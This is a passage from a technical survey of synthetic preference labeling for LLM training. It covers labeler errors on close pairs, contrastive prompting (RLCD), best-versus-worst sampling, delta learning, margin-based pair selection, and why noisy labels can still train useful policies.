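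Claude's drop may have come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from being fooled by its own style. The selection kept only questions that Claude sometimes got wrong, and a labeler will do badly on questions it finds hard, whoever wrote the answers. Either way, the result is the same for a developer who uses one model as both policy and labeler, because every pair with one right and one wrong answer comes from a question that the model can't answer reliably.

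Tan and colleagues also compared how well models judged the answers with how well they solved the same questions. Overall accuracy on the two tasks was almost equal for three of the four models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3 percent at judging and 64.6 percent at solving. But the results differed by subject. GPT-4o judged 75 percent of the math pairs correctly but solved 59 percent of the problems, while Claude solved 88 percent of the coding problems but judged 64 percent of the pairs correctly. This may be because a faulty step in a calculation can be visible on the page, whereas finding a bug can require working out what the program does on an unusual input.

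Lambert's point that judging an answer is easier than writing one mostly doesn't hold for these pairs. Recognizing the better of two poems may take less skill than writing it, but when two solutions look equally plausible, the labeler must rely mostly on its own ability to solve the problem.

### When the outputs have different strengths

In the signal-to-noise model, quality is a single number. Many close pairs don't fit this model because each output is better in some respect. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how LLM labelers handle such pairs. In the study, 21 models labeled about 50,000 pairs, first for overall preference and then separately for 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy.

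When two labelers chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attributes. In one pair, 19 labelers split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent verdict found the first more insightful. They saw the same differences but weighed them differently. Agreement on attributes is somewhat overstated, because Cao and colleagues counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the outputs swapped places, which leaves out attributes a labeler was unsure about.

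Agreement was much lower on questions of fact. Labelers that chose different winners agreed on which final answer was correct only 66 percent of the time, and on which output was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time. Misreading, the kind of error in the signal-to-noise model, therefore still accounts for many disagreements about correctness. Reading each output more accurately would not settle disagreements about taste.

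Cao and colleagues then kept each labeler's judgments of the attributes but replaced its weights with ones fitted to each dataset's reference labels. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. Wrong weights therefore explain part of the error, but most of it remained.

### People and close pairs

People also agree less when the outputs are close. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and human labelers was lowest for models with similar win rates, but that figure can't show whether GPT-4 or the labelers had trouble ranking the outputs. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgments with one another. They trained a model to talk with dementia patients, then asked six caregivers and four other experts to compare its replies with those of other models. Three people judged each of 400 pairs and could declare a tie.

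The evaluators agreed well when the other model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model without the special training. Their kappa was 0.78, on a scale where, as with alpha, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When the other model was GPT-5.4, kappa was 0.43. Their written comments show that some preferred the reply that sounded more natural, while others preferred the one that did more to calm the patient and move the care task forward.

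Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when seven people judged 21 of the pairs that LLM labelers had disagreed about most. The people agreed on the better output 57.6 percent of the time, but on 92.8 percent of the verdicts about individual attributes. Although the sample is tiny and limited to disputed pairs, it suggests that people, too, can see the same differences and disagree about which output is better.

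Song and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.7's labels with the human majority's. Claude scored both replies in each pair, and a small difference in scores counted as a tie. Its label differed from the majority's on 75 of the 400 pairs. In 51 of these, people had called a tie and Claude had narrowly favored one reply. Claude and the majority chose opposite winners in only 24 pairs, or 6 percent. If people had been forced to pick a winner every time, many of the 51 would have looked like labeling errors by either Claude or the people, even though the people saw no clear difference between the replies.

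## Making the two outputs differ more

Labelers make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, so a developer can get more accurate labels from the same labeler by giving it outputs that differ more in quality. Some methods make it so predictable which output is better that no labeler has to compare the two. But wide gaps in quality also have drawbacks, and researchers disagree about how wide the gaps should be.

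### One prompt for each output

Yang and colleagues proposed RLCD, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, to replace same-prompt pairs. It has three steps for each prompt:

1. Write a positive version of the prompt, which asks for the desired quality, and a negative version, which asks for its opposite.
2. Sample one output from each version, using the same model.
3. Label the output of the positive version as preferred, without comparing the two.

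The rest of training is the same as in RLAIF.

Most of the prompts were conversations that ended with "Assistant:". For helpfulness, the positive version ended with "Assistant (giving a helpful response):" and the negative one with "Assistant (giving an unhelpful response):". To increase the contrast, each version gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description. Otherwise the two versions used the same words. Keeping the other words the same matters because a reward model can learn any consistent difference between preferred and rejected outputs, including ones unrelated to helpfulness.

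In the conversation where both same-prompt outputs gave advice on spreading an insulting claim, the reply from RLCD's positive prompt said that spreading it was a bad idea because the claim was probably false and could seriously harm the person. The negative prompt's reply began "By all means, please do", so the automatic label is clearly right in this case.

The model does not always follow the description, so some automatic labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues checked them against the same human-trained reward model as the RLAIF labels:

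| Task and model | Accuracy of RLAIF labels | Accuracy of RLCD labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-7B | 56% | 68% |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-30B | 66% | 74% |
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-7B | 44% | 54% |
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-30B | 46% | 60% |

RLCD's labels were more accurate in every row but still contained many errors. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread under both versions, an accuracy of 68 percent means that the versions differ in average quality by about two thirds of a standard deviation. An accuracy of 54 percent means they differ by only about a seventh of a standard deviation. The true differences are probably larger, because the reference reward model also made errors.

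Yang and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B on each set of labels and had people compare the resulting models on 200 examples per task. They converted the ratings so the two models' scores add up to 9. With pairs from LLaMA-7B, RLCD beat RLAIF by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness, 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness and 5.97 to 3.03 on story outlines. With pairs from LLaMA-30B, the scores were much closer, at 4.71 to 4.29, 4.51 to 4.49 and 4.76 to 4.24.

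The advantage came from more than the positive prompt. When Yang and colleagues sampled both outputs from the positive version and labeled them as in RLAIF, GPT-4 still preferred the RLCD model to the one trained on those pairs in 81 to 90 percent of comparisons on the main quality for each task. Fine-tuning on the positive outputs without pairs also did worse than RLCD on helpfulness and outlines, although people rated the two about equal on harmlessness with 7B data.

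### When judging works better

To separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the LLaMA model label them by comparison. They trained one policy on RLCD's automatic labels and another on the new labels, then had GPT-4 compare the two. At 7B, GPT-4 chose the policy trained on automatic labels 86 percent of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and 89 percent on outlines. LLaMA-7B could evidently write a better and a worse output on request, but it was bad at identifying the better one afterwards.

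At 30B, these figures dropped to 55, 47 and 36 percent, so comparison became competitive and looked clearly better for outlines. But GPT-4 may overstate the result for outlines, since it also preferred RLAIF to RLCD on that task at 30B, while people slightly preferred RLCD.

Unlike the automatic label, a labeler can correct the pairs in which the model ignored its instructions. Current labelers are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so a developer who uses contrasting prompts today should usually have a labeler check the pairs too. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a strong enough labeler, it could even be worthwhile to make the outputs more similar, to create harder examples.

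In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared RLCD with same-prompt pairs labeled by Llama-3.3-70B. They trained three models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks and used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with its untrained version. Same-prompt pairs did better than RLCD in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, by one to four points, tied in one and did worse in one.

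The outcome depended on the labeling procedure. This version of RLAIF had the labeler reason before answering and judge each pair in both orders. When Lin and colleagues labeled same-prompt pairs with the older procedure from *Constitutional AI*, RLCD won all nine comparisons. Pairs of similar outputs are therefore a problem mainly for developers whose labeler is weak or used poorly.

### The best and worst of many samples

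A developer with a reward model can also sample many outputs from one prompt, score them, and train on the best and the worst. If the scores are normally distributed, two random samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by 2.33, and the best and worst of 200 by about 5.5.

Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several outputs makes the labels much more accurate. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality among outputs of the same prompt, the higher-scoring output is better in 67 percent of random pairs. That rises to about 81 percent when the pair is the highest and lowest scorer of five outputs, and to about 98 percent with 200 outputs.

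Yet accurate labels do not guarantee better training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO on the best and worst of 5 to 200 samples. Taking more samples did not steadily improve the models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one closest to the average score, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing the outputs two standard deviations above and below the average usually gave the best results. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length. That was about three points more than with the best and worst outputs.

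Training on pairs of the best and worst outputs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Xiao and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting. A plausible reason is that the worst of 200 outputs often has an obvious defect that the policy rarely produces, so learning to avoid it helps little.

Their practical recipe is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. With this recipe, performance improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point. Under a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the two outputs differ less than in the pairing that tested best.

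### A stronger and a weaker model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) takes the two outputs from models of different sizes in the same family and labels the larger model's output as preferred without checking it. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of these labels when the models were Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B.

Both models can be weaker than the policy they help to train. Geng and colleagues used the Qwen pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data instead raised it to 63.0, but that dataset used outputs from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels.

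In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it learned to imitate outputs from weaker models, but rose to 64.5 when it instead learned to prefer those same outputs to even worse ones.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's. Faults that the teachers share cancel out, and the remaining difference points toward the right answers, even if the student is already better than both teachers. The proof requires that the teachers' other differences don't reinforce the student's existing errors, and they rarely do so by chance when there are many parameters.

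One experiment tested how large the quality gap between the two outputs should be by pairing seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 ways and having GPT-4o score the outputs from 1 to 5. Training gains grew until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's outputs over those of the 32B and 14B models, made the policy worse than before training. Both outputs in those pairs were far better than the policy's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

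The developers of the Olmo 3 models adopted this method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a high contrast between the two outputs was critical for gains from DPO. For pairs judged by a GPT model, the developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected outputs. These pairs clearly outperformed their previous preference data. The judged pairs and the pairs labeled by model size improved different skills, so the developers used both.

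### What else differs between the outputs

Two models differ in more than quality, and the policy can learn the other differences too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label when one model always writes the preferred output. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred model's outputs and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, then guessing from that feature alone, with a coin flip when it doesn't separate the two outputs, is right with probability

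$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the preferred model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its outputs and the other model uses them in 30 percent, the presence of bullet points predicts 75 percent of the labels. Collecting more data from the same two models does not weaken this pattern.

The patterns were strong. Qwen3-4B's output was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on formatting features, such as bold text, in answers to school math problems. The classifier, which was not given length, ranked a random preferred output above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time for one pair of models and 100 percent for another.

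Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on a dataset of outputs from many models, ranked by an LLM, raised its benchmark scores by 4.8 points on average. When the outputs for the same prompts came from fixed pairs of models instead, training lowered its scores by 0.1 points on average. During training, the policies learned to predict the fixed-pair labels much more accurately, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. This is what one would expect if they had learned the preferred model's style.

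Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of four policies, but their results remained well below those from judged data. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences directly, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

The results of Curci and colleagues conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the OLMo 2 preference data with a single pair of models. The two studies trained different policies, and Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, so it is unclear how often the method works. Before training on such pairs, a developer should at least check whether length or formatting predicts the labels.

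In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when only one side of the pair always came from the same model. Their policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when both sides came from a mixture of sources, 23.4 when every preferred output came from the policy and every rejected one from another model, and 15.9 when this was reversed. The last score may be lowest because DPO then keeps lowering the probability of the policy's own outputs.

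RLCD avoids differences between models, but its prompts can still introduce a cue. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from the harmlessness prompts because the policy quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Their helpfulness policy also wrote 118 tokens per reply, compared with 35 for RLAIF at 7B. Some of the extra length was useful detail, but such pairs don't distinguish a preference for detail from a preference for length.

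Preference training can exaggerate a feature far beyond anything in the training data. Geng and colleagues took a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per output and trained it to prefer outputs with three headings over outputs with two. The trained model averaged 81 headings per output and made almost every word a heading. The same extrapolation that lets a model outperform its teachers can also exaggerate a harmless stylistic habit.

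### Writing the second output to a chosen label

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to control the difference more closely. They sample the first output normally and then choose whether the second should be better or worse. The model rewrites the first output accordingly, using a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness. For example, it might make a summary worse by leaving out an important point and getting a fact wrong. An LLM labeler can then filter out failed rewrites.

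Shen and colleagues describe this as a compromise between label noise and distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the outputs a reward model learns from and those it later scores. Same-prompt pairs have little shift but noisy labels. RLCD has cleaner labels, but it alters the prompts for both outputs, while RMBoost alters the prompt for only one.

They tested this by adding pairs written by PaLM 2 to human-labeled data and training reward models on the mixture. The table shows how often Gemini-Nano-1, a small Google model, then predicted the reference preferences in three test sets.

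| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rated or original data only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| With RLAIF pairs | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| With best-and-worst pairs | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| With RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| With RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Adding ordinary RLAIF pairs made the reward model worse on all three, while RLCD and RMBoost pairs improved it. The large gains on UltraFeedback call for some caution, because Shen and colleagues kept only test pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5 points, which favors a reward model trained on pairs with wide gaps.

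RMBoost's lead over RLCD was less consistent when the reward models were trained on synthetic pairs alone. Across four reward models and three test sets, RMBoost won seven comparisons, lost four and tied one. It also used about 30 percent more tokens than RLCD. The list of qualities seems important, since replacing it with a plain request for a good or bad response lowered accuracy on question answering from 68.0 to 63.7 percent.

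### Easy pairs first

A correct label on an easy pair can still add little to the reward model's training. If the model already gives the preferred output a 95 percent probability of being the better one, the pair affects the scores a tenth as strongly as it would at 50 percent.

RLCD's results seem to show this drawback. On helpfulness at 30B, its labels were eight points more accurate than RLAIF's. But when Yang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 human-labeled examples, RLCD's scored 66.7 percent and RLAIF's 66.2 percent. The contrasting prompts may also have produced outputs unlike those in the test, so the easiness of the pairs may not be the only reason the advantage shrank.

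Lin and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both easy and hard pairs by training the reward model in four stages:

1. An output from a positive prompt against one from a negative prompt, as in RLCD.
2. An ordinary output against one from a negative prompt.
3. An output from a positive prompt against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary outputs, labeled by Llama-3.3-70B.

Only the last stage needs a labeler. When GPT-4o checked the assumed labels in the two middle stages, it disagreed with 11 to 15 percent of them for outputs from Gemma-1-2B and 1 to 3 percent for outputs from Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models evidently follow the instructions more reliably.

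With LLaMA-3-8B as the policy, this order produced win rates over the untrained model of 93 percent on harmlessness, 95 percent on helpfulness and 92 percent on summaries. Training on same-prompt pairs alone gave 88, 90 and 85 percent. Reversing the stages gave 80, 82 and 81 percent, and shuffling them gave 86, 87 and 85 percent. In this experiment, adding easy pairs therefore helped only when they came early.

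### How large the margin should be

Many developers select pairs by their margin, the estimated difference in quality between the two outputs. Some studies from 2025 recommend large margins, others moderate or small ones, but the studies measure different things.

He and colleagues got their best results from pairs with moderate score gaps. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score outputs from 0 to 9 and trained policies on pairs with different gaps. Policies trained on gaps of 2 or 3 averaged 1.3 points higher than those trained on gaps of 1, and 5.4 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more.

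Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favor small margins, but they use implicit margins. An implicit margin is the difference between the DPO scores of the preferred and rejected outputs, which depend on how much more probable training has made each one. It measures how strongly a model has already learned to favor the preferred output, whereas an explicit margin, which comes from a separate reward model or labeler, estimates how much better that output is.

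| Study | What the margin compares | Where the labels come from | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Average GPT-4o scores of two models | Model size | At least about 0.55 points out of 5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward model scores within one policy's samples | The same reward model | Wide, but not the widest |
| He and colleagues | LLM scores from 0 to 9, across several models | The same LLM | 2 or 3 points |
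| Qi and colleagues | Implicit scores from an already trained model | Existing human and synthetic datasets | The smallest 10 percent |

A pair can have a large explicit margin and a small implicit one when one output is clearly better but the model hasn't learned to favor it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, therefore subtract the implicit margin from the explicit one and train on the pairs where the result is largest. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better when trained on the top 40 percent of pairs chosen this way than on pairs chosen by either margin alone.

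The subtraction ignores the direction of each margin, which helps to avoid wrong labels. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's margin was 5.5 in favor of the correct one. If direction counted, the difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the pair would seem extremely valuable. Ignoring direction gives 0.7, which is below average, so their method would probably leave the pair out.

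This is a weakness in the method of Qi and colleagues, who keep the sign of the implicit margin and rank the most negative margins first. In those pairs, the trained model prefers the rejected output. The model can learn something useful from some of them, but others are mislabeled. Qi and colleagues favor small margins because such pairs cause larger updates, which help only if the label is right. Even so, models trained on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest margins beat models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5 percent of comparisons.

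The findings of He and colleagues may conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues mostly because the outputs they compared varied by different amounts. He and colleagues mixed outputs from many models, so a gap of 4 points usually meant that the rejected output was plainly bad. Xiao and colleagues compared samples from one policy, which vary less. If such samples had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the 0-to-9 scale, their best pairing would have a gap of 2.4 points, which He and colleagues would call moderate. Both studies also found that the widest gaps gave worse results.

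The quality of the rejected output relative to the policy's average also matters. When Xiao and colleagues paired a chosen output two standard deviations above average with a rejected output one standard deviation above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 34.6 percent, nearly 14 points below their best result. The two outputs were close in quality, but training also pushed the policy away from an output better than its own average. The same may have happened when Geng and colleagues paired outputs from Qwen's 72B model with outputs from its 32B and 14B models.

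In both studies, labels were also less reliable when margins were small. A reward model makes more mistakes when it gives two outputs similar scores, and model size is a poor guide to which output is better when the two models are about equally good. The bad results from close pairs may therefore come partly from wrong labels. A developer whose labeler stays accurate on close pairs could probably use smaller margins than these studies recommend.

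## Why inaccurate labels still train useful models

Labels don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the best LLM labels differed from human labels on 22 to 31 percent of pairs. Yet people liked the summaries and helpful replies from policies trained on these LLM labels about as much as those from policies trained on human labels. This result needs explaining, because every wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

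### Random errors cancel

Suppose that when only one of two summaries mentions the post's main point, perfect labels favor that summary 60 percent of the time. A labeler that gets 20 percent of its labels wrong at random will favor it 56 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and one that gets 30 percent wrong will favor it 54 percent of the time. The errors weaken the preference for the main point, but it will still be detectable with enough labels.

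An error rate of $e$ shrinks the lead over 50 percent by a factor of $1-2e$. The random variation in a percentage falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. The information in each label is therefore proportional to

$$(1-2e)^2$$

In the example, the lead is twice its standard error after about 100 perfect labels, 280 labels that are 80 percent right, or 625 labels that are 70 percent right. It therefore takes 2.25 times as many 70 percent labels to match the 80 percent labels. At a hundredth of the price, though, the 70 percent labels give about 44 times as much information per dollar as the 80 percent labels. Even labels that are 55 percent right would give nearly three times as much at that price.

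*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of agents that learned Atari games, allows a rough check. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer labels from an oracle that knew the true reward. By the formula, that gap corresponds to a human error rate of about 11 percent. The real rate may have been lower, because the study suggests that inconsistency between contractors and an uneven rate of labeling may also have contributed to the gap.

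The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. An LLM that overrates confident answers does so in every pair, so collecting more of its labels doesn't correct the error. More labels can even do harm if most of them are wrong. Only 44 percent of LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels were right by the standard that Yang and colleagues used, so a larger dataset would have reinforced the wrong preference.

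The training method also has to average out the errors instead of fitting them. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) compares methods for control tasks at error rates from 0 to 20 percent. The performance of individual methods fell by up to 73 percent on some datasets, although the formula implies that fewer than three times as many labels would make up for a 20 percent error rate. Some methods try to allow for errors explicitly, such as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which assumes that the share of flipped labels is known and in practice estimates it by cross-validation.

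### Errors fall where they cost least

The formula treats all errors alike, but labelers make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the worse output is nearly as good as the better one. The signal-to-noise model shows how much this helps. Suppose a developer keeps whichever output the labeler picks. The gain over picking at random, as a share of the gain from always picking the better output, is

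$$\frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_D^2}}$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the spread in quality and $\sigma_D$ the spread of the labeler's misreadings. If the two are equal, the labeler is right 75 percent of the time and captures 71 percent of the possible gain. If the same errors fell evenly on close and distant pairs, the 25 percent of wrong picks would cancel a third of the gain from the 75 percent of right ones, and the labeler would capture only 50 percent. The model gives a better result because the average quality gap in mislabeled pairs is only about half that in correctly labeled ones.

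| Label accuracy | Gain captured if errors fall evenly | Gain captured in the signal-to-noise model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 31% |
| 70% | 40% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% |

Brocai and Becker (2026) make the same case in *Pair Difficulty Matters* for rankings built from many comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible labels differ by the gap between the two outputs' scores. When the gap is near zero, both labels fit the ranking almost equally well, and errors tend to average out. When the gap is large, a wrong label is much stronger evidence against the correct ranking.

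In a simulation, all the labelers agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60 percent of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more a labeler's disagreements fell on pairs far apart in the true ranking, the less its own ranking matched the true one. Labelers differed less in ranking accuracy when overall agreement was higher, or when they chose at random on close pairs instead of choosing the output the simulated human had rejected.

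Brocai and Becker had six small models compare 200 school texts that people had rated for readability and 200 student essays that people had rated for quality. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict whichever text came first for only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. In the quarter of pairs furthest apart in readability, Gemma's verdicts were consistent 46 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in the closest quarter. Its verdicts on the distant pairs were evidently enough to produce a ranking about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's.

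Across all 12 combinations of model and text collection, the accuracy of a model's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's consistency on distant pairs and about 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. Twelve data points are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

A ranking of 200 texts includes many distant pairs, and each text takes part in many comparisons. Preference data often has one pair per prompt, with both outputs from the same policy, so there may be few clear pairs to make up for the unclear ones. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason why this matters. They studied regret, the quality lost by choosing the output with the highest estimated score instead of the truly best one. Inaccurate scores do no harm if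 the best output leads by more than the error, so clear preferences allow a much tighter limit on regret:

$$\text{regret} \le c\,\left(\text{squared error of the scores}\right)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where preferences aren't guaranteed to be clear, to 1, where the best output always wins clearly. If we ignore the constant, a squared error of 0.001 means regret is at most 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0 and at most 0.001 when $\alpha$ is close to 1. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues made a growing share of the training pairs ambiguous by drawing their label probabilities from between 40 and 60 percent. Regret rose as the share grew, so a model learns less from a dataset made up mostly of close pairs, even though errors on those pairs may do little harm.

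### A reward model can be more accurate than its labels

A reward model fits a single scoring function to many thousands of labels. Real preferences recur across pairs, while random errors tend to cancel out, so the model can score a pair correctly even when that pair's label is wrong.

The appendices to Lee and colleagues' paper let us compare labels with the reward models trained on them. All the reward models started from the extra-small version of PaLM 2. Both columns show agreement with human labels, but on different test pairs.

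| Task and labeler | Agreement of the labels with people | Agreement of the reward model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, extra-small PaLM 2 | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Summaries, large PaLM 2, bare question | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, large PaLM 2, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness, large PaLM 2 | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness, large PaLM 2 | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward model did better than its labels in two rows and worse in three. For summaries, the first column covers only pairs on which the human labeler was confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the table may understate how well those reward models did. The drops may have occurred because the reward model was very small and couldn't learn every distinction a large labeler makes.

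Reward models trained on human labels give stronger support. One such model agreed with held-out human labels on 79.3 percent of pairs of summaries, while two people agree with each other on about 75 percent. By the agreement formula used earlier, each person is right about 85 percent of the time and the reward model about 91 percent. These figures are rough because the model learned from the same people and will share some of their biases, which raises its agreement with them without making it more accurate.

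Averaging over many labels removes noise but not bias. A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes and writes outputs unlike those in the training data. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having a labeler score the policy's outputs directly during training, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with a labeler of the same size. The reward model's disadvantages therefore outweighed any benefit from averaging out label errors.

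### Policies trained on synthetic labels

The direct test is to train two policies that differ only in who labeled the data. Lee and colleagues did this with two extra-small PaLM 2 policies, training one on labels from people and the other on labels from the large PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators ranked the outputs of both policies and of the baseline model they had both started from. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, so the researchers also estimated how often each would have won if the outputs had been equally long.

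| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF wins against the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF wins against the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF wins against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

More than half of the apparent gain on summaries thus came from length, but it did so equally for both kinds of label.

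For harmlessness, evaluators judged each reply on its own and rated 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline. This measure doesn't penalize unhelpful refusals, so the higher score doesn't show that the RLAIF policy was better overall.

The policies did equally well even though their reward models differed in accuracy. The reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human labels 79.3 percent of the time on summaries, 76.0 percent on helpfulness and 72.1 percent on harmlessness. Those trained on synthetic labels matched them 74.2, 67.8 and 69.7 percent of the time. The test favors the models trained on human labels, because the same group of people supplied the training and test labels. But the harmlessness result shows that a reward model can match human labels less often and still train a policy that people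 rate as more harmless.

Using a much worse labeler made surprisingly little difference to the trained policy. When the extra-small PaLM 2 model labeled pairs of summaries, it chose the same position before and after the two summaries were swapped on 56 percent of pairs. The policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68 percent of the time. At equal length it won 59 percent of the time, the same as the policy trained on the large labeler's labels.

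Lee and colleagues also found evidence pointing the other way when they trained two policies on labels from the large model, using prompts that gave 76.1 and 78.0 percent agreement with people. By the $(1-2e)^2$ formula, the better labels carry only about 15 percent more information. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent at equal length, even though its reward model was less accurate (74.2 percent against 77.9). Only one policy was trained per prompt, so the difference may partly be luck, but the result suggests that a few points of accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between reward models.

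Lee and colleagues also combined synthetic and human labels for summaries. Training on both gave a win rate of 71 percent against the baseline, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The number of labels evidently did not limit the policy, and in that situation cheaper labels help less than their information per dollar suggests.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run. Their synthetic labels came from the standard simulated labeler in that field, not from an LLM. Policies trained on human and synthetic labels could perform similarly even when the labels did not agree strongly. Training only on examples where people agreed with one another did not meaningfully improve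 the policies either, which fits the idea that errors on disputed pairs do little harm. Human labels gave better performance early in training and synthetic ones at the end, possibly because people find it harder to compare movements once all of them are fairly good.

### Real errors and random flips

If most of a labeler's errors are minor, they should do less harm than the same number of random errors. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested this with a labeler of only 125 million parameters. They trained it on half of a set of human preference labels and had it label the pairs in the other half. Then they trained one policy on its labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs, and scored both policies' outputs with a separate reward model.

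The small labeler agreed with people on 60.6 percent of pairs, yet a policy with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 when trained on the labeler's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels. Repeating the experiment with other random splits gave averages of 4.81 and 4.67, and the runs varied enough that chance could explain the difference. Training on the labeler's labels also gave higher scores for six other base models, but when GPT-4 compared outputs directly, the two kinds of policy were about even. The safest conclusion is that the small labeler's labels were as useful for training as human labels.

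This labeler had learned from human labels, so it is more like a reward model that averages out human errors than an LLM following a prompt. GPT-4 labeled the same pairs from a prompt alone, and the policy trained on its labels scored 4.52.

To compare with random errors, Tao and Li flipped human labels at random until 60.6 percent matched the originals, the same agreement rate as the small labeler's. The score fell to 3.91. The policy scored 4.01 when trained only on pairs where the small labeler had contradicted people, but 1.53 when trained only on randomly flipped labels, worse than before any training.

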